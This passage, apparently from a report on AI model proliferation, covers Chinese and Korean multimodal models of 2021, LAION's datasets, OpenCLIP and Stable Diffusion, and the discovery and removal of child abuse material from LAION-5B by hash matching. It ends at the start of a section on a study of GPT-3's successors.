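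M6-100B has ten times as many parameters as M6-10B, but it is really the small base model with extra parts. It has the same number of layers, the same width and the same number of attention heads as M6-base. The additional parameters are in the experts, which are alternative versions of one component of a layer, the feed-forward network. For each token x, a small gating network gives every expert i a score g(x)ᵢ and converts the scores into proportions:

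p(x)ᵢ = exp(g(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(g(x)ⱼ)

Only the one or two experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer's output is the sum of their results, weighted by these proportions:

y = Σ p(x)ᵢ × Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts only

With one expert per token, M6-100B does about as much computation on each token as the 327-million-parameter base model, and with two it does somewhat more. M6-10B uses all of its 10 billion parameters for every token, which takes about thirty times as much computation as the base model. Training M6-100B therefore takes much less computation per token than training M6-10B, even though M6-100B is the larger model.

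M6-100B was also no better than M6-10B at predicting text. Its loss was 2.297, compared with 2.253 for M6-10B (lower is better), although it needed only about half the time. The comparison is rough because M6-10B had a head start from earlier training on plain text. Lin and colleagues report test results mostly for the other two sizes, M6-base and M6-10B. On 200 questions about pictures, human judges accepted 71.0% of M6-base's answers and 74.7% of M6-10B's, compared with 66.8% for a model without the pre-training.

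The team used Whale, Alibaba's own software for dividing a model among GPUs, for M6-100B because the existing software for mixtures of experts required Google's TPUs. The companies and universities that trained large models in 2021 commonly combined borrowed tools with their own.

### March: BriVL, a Chinese counterpart to CLIP

Ten days after M6, a team from Renmin University of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented BriVL, the first model from the WenLan project. BriVL works on the same principle as OpenAI's CLIP. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *WenLan* that they started the project in September 2020, four months before OpenAI announced CLIP.

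The main difference is a way to save hardware. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the same batch, so it needs enormous batches. Huo and colleagues used batches of just 2,048 pairs but kept a queue of 16,384 embeddings from recent batches as additional wrong answers. They took this technique from MoCo, an earlier method for training image models. The difficulty is that the encoders change at every step, so old embeddings soon stop being comparable with new ones. MoCo deals with this by using a second, slowly changing copy of each encoder to fill the queue. After every step the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder:

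new copy = 0.99 × old copy + 0.01 × current encoder

Training BriVL took seven days on 128 GPUs. Huo and colleagues compared this with the 12 days and 256 GPUs that OpenAI had used for CLIP, but they used A100s, which are newer and faster than OpenAI's V100s. BriVL also needed less training from scratch, because its text encoder was built around a published Chinese language model and its image encoder used published vision networks. The model was trained on 30 million pairs 15 times over, for a total of 450 million, about a thirtieth of CLIP's total.

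Huo and colleagues report that BriVL outperformed CLIP at matching pictures with Chinese captions. On a public set of 30,000 images, BriVL ranked a correct caption first 20.3% of the time, compared with 13.4% for CLIP. On their own test set, the figures were 36.1% and 7.3%. These results indicate that a Chinese user in 2021 would have got better matches from BriVL than from the available version of CLIP and a translation program. They don't show that BriVL was the better model, because CLIP was tested on machine translations of the captions and the second test set came from the same collection as BriVL's training data. The CLIP model tested must also have been one of the smaller ones, since OpenAI had not yet published the largest.

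The team planned to move on to 10 billion parameters and 500 million pairs. The next version, described in October in *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model* (2021), had 5.3 billion parameters. Its dataset had 650 million pairs, according to the survey *Large-scale Multi-Modal Pre-trained Models* (2023). The Chinese collection WuDaoMM was the same size, but its developers released only 5 million pairs, according to *WuDaoMM* (2022). An outsider who wanted to repeat such work would still have had to gather most of the data.

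### May: Naver's HyperCLOVA

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, announced HyperCLOVA on 25 May 2021. Naver said the model had 204 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. The model worked only with text, and Naver said it would add images later.

The technical paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), lists eight smaller versions of HyperCLOVA, the largest with 82 billion parameters. The researchers trained that version on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days, using 1,024 A100 GPUs and software based on Megatron-LM. They used a version trained on 300 billion tokens for Naver's own applications. The longer run would have taken about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula for dense models, a little under half the compute for GPT-3.

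Naver may well have trained a 204-billion-parameter model too, since nothing in the paper rules it out. But outsiders can check only the 82-billion model, for which they have the design, the training data and the test results. HyperCLOVA would therefore rank above GPT-3 in a list based on announcements but well below it in one based on papers.

The paper better supports the claim that Korean needed its own model. Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was in Korean, while Naver had 562 billion tokens of mostly Korean text, nearly half of it from blogs. Kim and colleagues also changed how the software splits text into tokens. The method used for GPT-3 breaks a Korean character into three pieces and ignores the particles and endings that Korean attaches to words. Splitting the words by grammar first raised the share of exact answers on a Korean reading test from 51.3% to 55.3% for a small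 version of the model and improved results on most of the other tasks.

### May: CogView, a model anyone could download

CogView, a large text-to-image transformer, appeared a day after Naver's announcement. Researchers from Tsinghua, Alibaba and BAAI had trained it to produce pictures from Chinese captions, and they put the code and weights online. OpenAI had announced the first such model, DALL·E, less than five months earlier and was still withholding its main part.

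Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) state in *CogView* that OpenAI "independently proposed the same idea" and released it earlier. It is hard to tell how independent the two projects were. CogView compresses pictures into a token grid of the same size as DALL·E's, with the same number of possible values per token, and its developers had read the DALL·E paper by the time they wrote their own. They made other choices themselves, including how to weight the loss. For DALL·E, Ramesh and colleagues gave the text only an eighth of the weight. Ding and colleagues weighted text and image tokens equally, because their small experiments suggested that learning to predict the text was essential. When they set the text's weight to zero, the model drew pictures unrelated to the caption.

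They also found a different solution to the main engineering problem. DALL·E's developers had struggled with corrections too small for 16-bit numbers. In CogView the numbers became too large, and an ordinary transformer of this size failed within 1,000 steps. Ding and colleagues made two changes. The overflow often occurred at a normalisation step, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard range. Dividing the whole list by its largest value beforehand does not affect the result, so they did that first:

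LayerNorm(x) = LayerNorm(x / max(x))

Ding and colleagues also added a second normalisation at the end of each block of the network, which stopped large values from building up from layer to layer. These changes are simpler than OpenAI's method, which uses a separate scaling factor for each block. Ding and colleagues used the first of them again when training a 10-billion-parameter text model.

CogView has a third of DALL·E's parameters. Its developers trained it on 512 V100 GPUs for 144,000 steps of 6,144 sequences, each 1,088 tokens long. That is about 960 billion tokens, although the paper gives 96 billion. The paper's figure for DALL·E, 56 billion, is also about ten times too low. With the corrected token count, the formula gives roughly 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for CogView. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models, puts the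 total at 2.68 × 10^22, which also fits the higher token count. CogView therefore took a little over half as much compute as DALL·E.

The claim that CogView outperformed DALL·E rests on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs, with lower scores being better. On sharp images the two models nearly tied, with CogView at 27.1 and DALL·E at 27.5. CogView led clearly only after the researchers blurred all the pictures, scoring 19.4 against DALL·E's 28.0 at the lightest blur. FID is also a questionable guide. DM-GAN, an older system, beat both models on sharp images with 26.5, but human judges in the CogView team's evaluation ranked it last. The team could not include DALL·E in that evaluation because OpenAI had not released it.

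### June: Wu Dao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

On 1 June 2021 BAAI presented Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference and called it the largest model in the world. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported from the event that the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and could write poems, answer questions and generate pictures. VentureBeat reported that BAAI had trained it on 4.9 terabytes of Chinese and English text and images.

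Ding and Xiao found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, though much of the coverage treated it as a single one. The series included CogView, the second version of BriVL and a text model called Wen Yuan 2.0. M6 was also part of the release. *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, an article by Tsinghua University, which led the work, introduces Wu Dao as one model with 1.75 trillion parameters, but later lists four branches and links the figure to one of them, Wen Hui. Another branch, Wen Su, predicts protein structures and has little in common with the others.

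The 1.75 trillion parameters belong to a mixture of experts, so the figure needs the same caution as M6-100B's. Outsiders can't correct for this, because they would need to know the number of layers, the width and how many experts process each token, and Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly describes the model. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, shows how misleading such figures can be. It has 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao estimate that its training took 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifty-seventh of GPT-3's compute.

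Wu Dao 2.0 was still a considerable achievement in other ways. BAAI had built FastMoE, software for training mixtures of experts on ordinary GPUs with PyTorch, a widely used free programming framework. It published the software, so others could train such models without Google's hardware. Du also attributes the project's speed to China's supercomputers, which BAAI could use with help from staff who had worked on them.

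### July to December

In September the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented Zidong Taichu, a model for images, text and sound with 100 billion parameters, trained on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. In November Microsoft Research Asia and Peking University presented NÜWA, a model with only 870 million parameters that could produce and edit images and video. Ding and Xiao count NÜWA as a Chinese model, although one of its two developers belongs to an American company. Tables that assign each model to one country can therefore hide such partnerships.

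Sber, a majority state-owned Russian bank, followed DALL·E most openly and named its model ruDALL-E. In November it reportedly put a version with 1.3 billion parameters online but withheld the weights of a 12-billion version. Microsoft's Florence, from the same month, was closer to CLIP and reportedly used 900 million image-text pairs. LG's EXAONE followed in December with a reported 300 billion parameters. It was the second South Korean model in seven months to be announced as larger than GPT-3, and LG did not offer the weights for download.

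Baidu, the Chinese search company, introduced ERNIE-ViLG on 31 December. The model could draw a picture from a caption or write a caption for a picture. Ding and Xiao give its size as 10 billion parameters but found no figure for its training compute. Baidu had to translate the test's English captions into Chinese to compare the model with DALL·E, and reported that ERNIE-ViLG did better. The language difference and the lack of access to OpenAI's weights made the comparison hard to repeat, as with BriVL and CogView.

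### The reasons developers gave

Many of the developers wanted models that worked well in their own language. The M6 team gave this as its starting point. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led the Wu Dao project, had worked on the problem since at least 2013, when his group built a Chinese-English database to compensate for the shortage of knowledge in languages other than English. Translation partly made up for the shortage. About half of the captions used to train CogView were originally in English, and its developers translated them by machine.

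Naver also made a political argument. It said HyperCLOVA would bring South Korea "AI sovereignty" at a time when global models mostly worked in English or Chinese, and the head of its AI division spoke of technological independence from foreign companies. Similar worries existed in China, where OpenAI did not offer access to GPT-3. Ding and Xiao cite a BAAI expert who warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. Huawei and Baidu advertised the Chinese chips and software they had used.

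Commercial plans were more concrete. On 6 May, before announcing HyperCLOVA, Naver had begun using it in its search engine to correct typing errors and suggest search terms. Naver also planned to let small businesses write advertisements with the model. Alibaba used a version of CogView, trained on about 10 million captioned pictures of clothes, in its fashion production. Tang's team founded a company, Zhipu AI, to develop uses for Wu Dao. According to Tsinghua, it was also discussing uses with Alibaba, the search engine Sogou and the state news agency Xinhua.

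Prestige mattered as well, though developers had less reason to say so. Du observed that BAAI's leaders could hardly speak for five minutes without mentioning OpenAI, and that large parameter counts attract attention, which helps with recruitment and business. The desire for attention probably explains some of the headline figures. Mixtures of experts have real advantages, but they also let a laboratory announce a record parameter count with only a modest training run.

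In *Import AI 251*, Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who had just co-founded the AI company Anthropic, described HyperCLOVA as part of "generative model diffusion", meaning that several actors were now developing models like GPT-3. He named the volunteer group EleutherAI, the Chinese developers of the 200-billion-parameter text model PanGu, and Sberbank in Russia and LightOn in France, which were training smaller models. He argued that countries care how models represent them, because models reflect and magnify their training data, and that training a large model is also a way to demonstrate national ability.

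Clark described a trend he saw in announcements but did not try to measure it. His list puts finished models next to unfinished projects, such as EleutherAI's, and models near GPT-3's size next to much smaller ones. He said he would wait for technical details before deciding whether HyperCLOVA was truly comparable with GPT-3, and the later paper showed his caution was justified. All his examples were text models, but VentureBeat applied the idea to Wu Dao 2.0 within weeks, and the image-text models of the following months fit it just as well. Google and Microsoft had ordinary commercial reasons to keep up with OpenAI, however, so national pride does not explain all of these models.

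### Shared money, computers and staff in China

Model developers in China overlapped a good deal, although Clark wrote of separate actors each building its own model. Of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's study, 15 had more than one developer, and Tsinghua or BAAI was involved in 10. Three government-sponsored institutes connected many of the projects.

| Institute | City | Founded | Sponsors | Contribution |
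|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Beijing | 2018 | Science ministry, Beijing's government and party committee | Led Wu Dao; funded or co-developed CogView and others |
| Zhejiang Lab | Hangzhou | 2017 | Provincial government, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Helped to build BaGuaLu, a very large mixture of experts |
| Peng Cheng Lab | Shenzhen | 2018 | Provincial-level government | Provided computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan and co-developed PanGu |

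Ding and Xiao see these institutes as a change in how the Chinese state supports research. The state had usually awarded grants to individual projects through a national science foundation. The new institutes bring together researchers, companies and large computers, which suits models that are too expensive for an ordinary grant. VentureBeat reported that Beijing's government gave BAAI 340 million yuan, about $53 million, in 2018 and 2019 alone.

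For CogView, BAAI donated the money for GPUs, Alibaba contributed a research fund and staff, and the national science foundation added grants. Seven of the eleven authors were at Tsinghua, including Tang, who also held a post at BAAI. Six of the eleven had already co-written the M6 paper. BriVL came from different institutions, but BAAI and the science foundation also funded it, and BAAI later presented its successor as part of Wu Dao 2.0. Counting the Chinese models from 2021 therefore overstates the number of independent teams.

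The study is good evidence about the projects it covers. Ding and Xiao read the papers and official announcements, followed discussions on Chinese social media and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories, some of whom had worked on the models. They chose the models for their parameter counts and training compute and say the list is not exhaustive. But it includes ConSERT, a text model with 345 million parameters that took a few minutes to train on one GPU, so size can't have been the only criterion.

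Such a sample can't show how many Chinese organisations had capable models, because it leaves out any that a company or government body trained without announcing it, and nobody knows how many there were. It also can't show that collaboration was more common in China than elsewhere, because it contains no comparable set of Western projects. Ding and Xiao say that the Chinese government played a much larger role than Western governments did. This seems likely given the three institutes, but that judgement has to rely on knowledge from outside the sample.

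Some of the compute figures in the study are also unreliable. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the table gives 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but the machine-days given in the text work out to 3.1 × 10^23, more than seven times as much. For the earlier ERNIE 3.0, the table lists 10 billion parameters, 375 billion tokens and 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The usual formula gives about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a model of that size and that many tokens, nearly ten thousand times the figure in the table. These figures need recalculating before anyone uses them to decide which models exceed a compute threshold.

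Joint projects also make holders harder to count, because a list of developers does not show who kept the weights. When M6 appeared, Clark asked whether students and researchers at Tsinghua would be able to use it, or only Alibaba's staff. The M6 paper does not answer this question. Ding and Xiao write that the developers released the M6 dataset and that two later models, Wen Yuan 2.0 and BaGuaLu, used it. Tsinghua helped build both models, so the dataset may have reached only the original partners and their collaborators.

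## Open reproductions by volunteers and universities, 2021–2022

The organisations that built large image-text models in 2021 rarely shared their training data. Outsiders had OpenAI's papers, some of CLIP's weights, and DALLE-pytorch, an open-source version of DALL·E's design written by the programmer Phil Wang. They still needed several hundred million captioned pictures. LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit whose volunteers organised themselves on the chat service Discord, set out to collect them.

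### How LAION gathered its pictures

LAION did not have to search the web itself. An organisation called Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. By 2022 each snapshot covered around 3 billion pages. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe how they turned this archive into a dataset:

1. Their software went through Common Crawl's metadata files and picked out every image that had alt text.
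2. It downloaded each picture from its original address.
3. It dropped duplicates, texts of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than five kilobytes.
4. It ran CLIP on each remaining pair and dropped the pair if the cosine similarity between picture and text was below 0.3.

The team chose the cut-off of 0.3 by looking at examples. This last filtering step was automatic and replaced OpenAI's list of 500,000 search terms. A photograph of a bicycle with the alt text "red bicycle" would probably pass, while the same photograph with "click to enlarge" would probably be removed.

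LAION-400M came out in August 2021 with 413 million pairs of pictures and text. LAION released it as a list of links, so users download the pictures themselves. Each entry gives the picture's web address, text, dimensions and similarity score, and a tag for probable sexual content. LAION's free download program, img2dataset, could fetch 100 million pictures in 20 hours on one ordinary server with a fast connection, so the whole set took three to four days. To test the data, the team trained DALLE-pytorch on 7.2 million of the pairs, using a single gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. They judged the generated pictures to be "of sufficient quality" but did not measure them against DALL·E's.

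At the end of March 2022, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning*, LAION released a set 14 times as large. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not identify, often because the text was the name of a product or place. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 small rented computers did the downloading, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take four to six months. Filtering with CLIP then cut the 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. The cut-off was 0.28 for English and 0.26 for all other pairs, which a multilingual version of CLIP scored. LAION's members also ran the filter on their own computers, and Hugging Face and the British company Stability AI gave money and hosting space.

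Because the filter relied on CLIP's scores, it discarded good pairs that CLIP scored too low and kept some poor pairs that CLIP scored too high. Schuhmann and colleagues used ViT-B/32 because OpenAI's larger models were not available when they started. They expected that ViT-L/14 would have produced cleaner data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of this kind of filtering, describes the same procedure in DataComp, a later public dataset.

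### OpenCLIP and the Jülich supercomputer

Researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere published OpenCLIP, free software for training models like CLIP, in July 2021. With this software and LAION's data, reproducing CLIP required only the hardware. Much of it came from JUWELS Booster, a publicly funded supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, with 3,744 A100 GPUs. Jenia Jitsev, who worked at both LAION and the Jülich centre, led the largest study. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which allocates time on German machines, funded the computing at Jülich, and Stability AI provided time on a second cluster.

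In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues studied how the accuracy of such models grows with model size, data and training time. They trained three sizes of vision transformer on 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion LAION pairs, with separate runs of 3, 13 and 34 billion pairs, counting repeats, for each combination. They added one run each for two larger models, ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, which made 29 runs. The runs used 1,058,318 GPU-hours, or about 121 years on one GPU, and 370 megawatt-hours of electricity.

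The largest share, 229,665 GPU-hours, went into ViT-H/14. This model performs about 191 billion multiply-and-add operations to process one pair. Counting six operations for each of these, as in the formula for dense models, gives

6 × (1.91 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^10) ≈ 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about as much as DALL·E took, and nearly six times what the same calculation gives for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

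The table compares the results at the same image resolution. The last column gives the share of captions for which the right photograph was among the model's first five choices.

| Model | Dataset | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | Average of 35 tasks | Finding MS-COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 400 million, private | 13 billion | 75.5% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million, LAION | 13 billion | 73.1% | 51.5% | 68.4% |
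| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.3 billion, LAION | 34 billion | 75.2% | 54.6% | 71.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2.3 billion, LAION | 34 billion | 78.0% | 56.4% | 73.4% |

The first two rows are the fairest test of LAION's data because both models have the same design, number of pairs and length of training. OpenAI's model was 2.4 percentage points better on ImageNet, and OpenCLIP's was 7.3 points better at finding photographs. An OpenCLIP model of this size needed nearly six times the data and more than twice the training to match OpenAI's on ImageNet.

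Cherti and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each group selected its image-text pairs. OpenAI's search terms may have favoured the sort of objects that ImageNet contains, whereas LAION kept pairs whose image and text CLIP scored as similar, and searching for photographs depends on that similarity. They proposed an experiment to check this but did not run it.

They also fitted a curve to the results:

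E = β × C^α

E is the error rate, C is the training compute, and β and α are constants fitted to the data. On ImageNet, α was −0.11 for OpenCLIP and −0.16 for OpenAI's models, so ten times the compute would reduce the error by 22% and 31% respectively. LAION's data again had the advantage for finding photographs. The OpenAI curves are based on only three vision transformers, because outsiders could not train more models on OpenAI's private data, but OpenAI's ResNets show the same pattern.

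The team had the same problem with 16-bit numbers as DALL·E's and CogView's developers. Training of the larger models broke down about halfway through, and lower learning rates and extra normalisation layers did not help. The team solved the problem by switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of magnitudes but is less precise.

Google's private models were still well ahead of those from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. CoCa, for example, reached 86.1% on ImageNet, helped by a large internal collection of labelled photographs.

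### From DALL·E mini to latent diffusion

Image generation took longer to reproduce because OpenAI had withheld DALL·E's transformer. Boris Dayma and collaborators built DALL·E mini, the first free substitute to reach a large public, in July 2021 during a programming event run by Hugging Face and Google. It followed DALL·E's two-stage plan on a much smaller scale and used a ready-made image compressor, VQGAN, from a research group at Heidelberg University. Its pictures were blurry and its faces distorted, but they were widely shared on social media by June 2022, when OpenAI still had a waiting list for DALL·E's successor. The developers later renamed the model Craiyon.

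Members of the VQGAN group had meanwhile found a way to make much better pictures with less computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) builds on the diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to a picture and having the network estimate the noise. The trained model generates a picture by removing noise in 25 to 1,000 steps. Earlier diffusion models produced excellent pictures but needed a lot of computation, because every step ran a large network over every pixel. Training the strongest of them often took hundreds of GPU-days, and generating 50,000 pictures took one A100 about five days, or nearly nine seconds each.

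Most of the data in a picture describes detail that people hardly notice, such as the exact grain of a lawn. A diffusion model that works on pixels has to process this detail at every step, in training and in use. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to deal with it once. It works like DALL·E's image compressor, except that its small grid, called a latent, holds continuous numbers instead of tokens. The diffusion model works only on latents. Its training loss is the average of

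‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²

where z_t is the latent after t steps' worth of added noise, ε is the noise, and ε_θ(z_t, t) is the network's estimate of it. When the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 256 × 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32, with 1,024 positions in place of 65,536. The decoder runs only once, at the end.

DALL·E's grid was the same size, but the transformer had to predict the tokens in it one at a time. The diffusion model refines all the positions of a latent together, so it also works with larger grids that keep more detail.

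To test how far to shrink the picture, the researchers trained models with factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32, each on a single A100. Factors between 4 and 16 worked well. Training was slow at 1 and 2, while at 32 the picture lost too much detail and quality soon stopped improving. After the same number of training steps, the model with a factor of 8 scored 38 points better than the pixel model on FID, the measure of realism used for CogView.

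For filling holes in photographs, shrinking each side of the grid by a factor of 4 left a sixteenth of the positions but cut the time for one pass through the data only from 20.7 hours to 7.7, a 2.7-fold speed-up. The pictures also improved, with FID falling from 24.7 to 15.2.

To make the model follow a caption, the researchers added cross-attention. A text encoder turns the caption into a list of embeddings, and at several layers of the diffusion network each position in the grid draws on the words most relevant to it:

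Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V

The queries Q come from the image positions, and the keys K and values V come from the words. Multiplying Q by K scores every word for every position. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of each query, keeps the scores moderate. The softmax then turns the scores into proportions for mixing the values.

Their text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters, and they trained it on LAION-400M. It scored an FID of 12.6 on MS-COCO captions, close to the 12.2 of GLIDE, a diffusion model from OpenAI with about four times as many parameters. Much of this performance came from guidance, in which the model estimates the noise both with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, the score was 23.3. The researchers, most of them at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and Heidelberg, had grants from the German economics ministry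 and the German Research Foundation. They put their trained models online.

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion used the same method in a larger training run, and Stability AI released its weights to the public in August 2022. Its developers trained it on three parts of LAION-5B: the English pairs, 170 million high-resolution pictures, and 120 million pictures that a simple program had rated as attractive based on their CLIP embeddings. Stability AI paid for the computing, reportedly about 150,000 A100-hours on Amazon's cloud, worth some $600,000 at market prices. The reported GPU time is about two-thirds of what OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 took.

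| Organisation | Type | Contribution to Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Munich and Heidelberg group | Universities | Latent diffusion, and several of the developers |
| LAION | Volunteer non-profit | Links and captions for training |
| Stability AI | Company | Computing, and money for LAION |
| Runway | Company | A developer, Patrick Esser, and the later release of version 1.5 |
| OpenAI | Company | CLIP, both to filter LAION's data and to read the user's prompt |

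OpenAI had no part in developing Stable Diffusion, but the model used the text encoder from CLIP's ViT-L/14, which OpenAI had published seven months earlier. In version 2.0, the developers replaced this encoder with the one from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14.

The model ran on a good gaming computer. Nineteen months after OpenAI announced DALL·E, anyone could download a better image generator, alter it and pass it on. Large companies also benefited from the volunteers' work. Google trained Imagen, an image generator it did not release, partly on LAION-400M.

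Schuhmann and colleagues recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research and warned against building it into products without careful study. Within months, Stability AI, one of their funders, sold access to a model trained on the dataset. The recommendation, like the advice in CLIP's model card, was not binding.

### Child abuse material in LAION-5B

A researcher noticed suspicious words in the captions of a public dataset and alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory in September 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel then looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023).

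The main tool was hashing, which reduces a picture to a short fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, so a computer can find a match without anyone viewing the picture. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Thiel combined both kinds with classifiers and searches for pictures similar to those already found, which can turn up images on no list. The researchers reported the images' web addresses to child-protection centres in the United States and Canada. The Canadian centre confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

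The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The validated cases are about one in 5.8 million entries. This count is a minimum because many of the original pictures had disappeared from the web by 2023 and hash lists contain only images that someone has already reported.

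LAION had used CLIP's embeddings to try to filter out illegal images before release, but the filter missed these. Messages on its Discord server show that its leaders knew of the risk in 2021. In its defence, LAION pointed out that the dataset contained only links, not images. But users had to download the images to train a model, and Thiel concluded that anyone who had done so, even in late 2023, possessed thousands of illegal images.

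LAION took LAION-5B and LAION-400M offline on 19 December 2023 and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect entries. It complained that it had heard about the report only a day before publication, from the news agency Bloomberg, and so had no time to act before the problem became public.

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) compared the dataset's entries with more than 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, as well as those from Thiel. It did not need to open any links, because in early 2023 it had stored a hash of every picture to protect the dataset against tampering. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as validated.

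If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with the old list could have compared it with the new one to find the abuse material. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, mostly ones its software had rated as probably sexual. Users can delete the same entries from their own copies without learning which ones were illegal. About 5.5 billion pairs remain, and people who want them must now state their affiliation and purpose.

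LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images and says this refutes claims of many thousands. The figure is an upper limit only for material that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024, because unreported abuse images would not have matched any hash. Some of the links were probably dead, which would lower the number of accessible images.

### What nobody could undo

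A new dataset does not change a model that has already been trained. It is unclear how much the abuse images affected Stable Diffusion. Thiel thought that they probably had some influence, particularly where the same image appeared repeatedly, but that a model that has learned about sexual activity and children can combine the two anyway. If so, removing the illegal pictures from the training data would not have been enough to prevent the model from producing such images. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Stability AI said that it had trained version 2.0 on a part of the dataset with less unsafe content, and it added filters to its newer models.

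Version 1.5, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit pictures, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still there. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's work on the dataset and called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn as well.

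The withdrawal came too late to have much effect. Other users have put version 1.5 back on the same website. One copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, carries a notice that it is a mirror with no connection to Runway, and another, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, is an "archival re-upload". No one can withdraw the copies on private computers or the many models that people have fine-tuned from them.

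Defenders of open data can point out that Thiel found the material because the dataset was open to inspection. LAION had made this argument when it released the dataset, writing that openness would reveal dangers that might otherwise go unreported. Birhane and colleagues had already found pornography and misogynist content in the smaller LAION-400M in 2021, and LAION responded with better tags in the larger set. Outsiders cannot run the same search on OpenAI's 400 million pairs or Google's billions. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treated the case as an extreme example of a wider problem, that developers often keep no clear record of their training data or do not share it. Thiel's team scanned only LAION-5B, so the finding gives no reason to think that private datasets are cleaner.

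The argument is sound for detection, but it is weaker as a defence of how LAION released the data, because the images were discovered almost 21 months after publication, when the data had been widely copied. Matching against hash lists before release would have caught many of the images, and LAION now recommends this to anyone who builds a dataset from the web. Developers can do this whether or not they intend to publish the data.

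### Open models of CLIP's type in 2025 and 2026

LAION's datasets are still the most common basis for copies of CLIP made outside large companies, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), but the strongest open models now come mainly from big companies. Google offers SigLIP 2, and in 2025 Meta published Meta CLIP 2, with a method for training on captions from around the world instead of mostly English ones. Another Meta project, *Perception Encoder* (2025), improved considerably on the original CLIP recipe. Its ViT-L/14, a design from 2021, was still improving after 24 billion training samples.

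Anyone who downloads these models can change them cheaply. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) retrained the first four of the 24 layers in Meta CLIP 2's text encoder to improve its handling of languages other than English. It used a million English captions, which GLM-5.1, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu, translated into ten languages. The training took about five hours on one GPU.

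## Why models spread and what slowed them: the evidence from GPT-3's successors

Volunteers and universities took about twenty months to match CLIP. No such group had matched GPT-3 by then, although OpenAI had described it eight months before CLIP. Ben Cottier investigated why in a study for Rethink Priorities. He did most of the research between April and August 2022 and revised the text until December. The study took about 500 hours, and he interviewed or wrote to about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

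### How Cottier chose his cases

Cottier studied nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is a dense network trained to predict the next token of a text, using at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine qualify. The other two, Huawei's PanGu-alpha and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, are clearly weaker than GPT-3, but he thought their histories were informative. He also found 13 qualifying models up to 1 September 2022 in a broader, less detailed survey.

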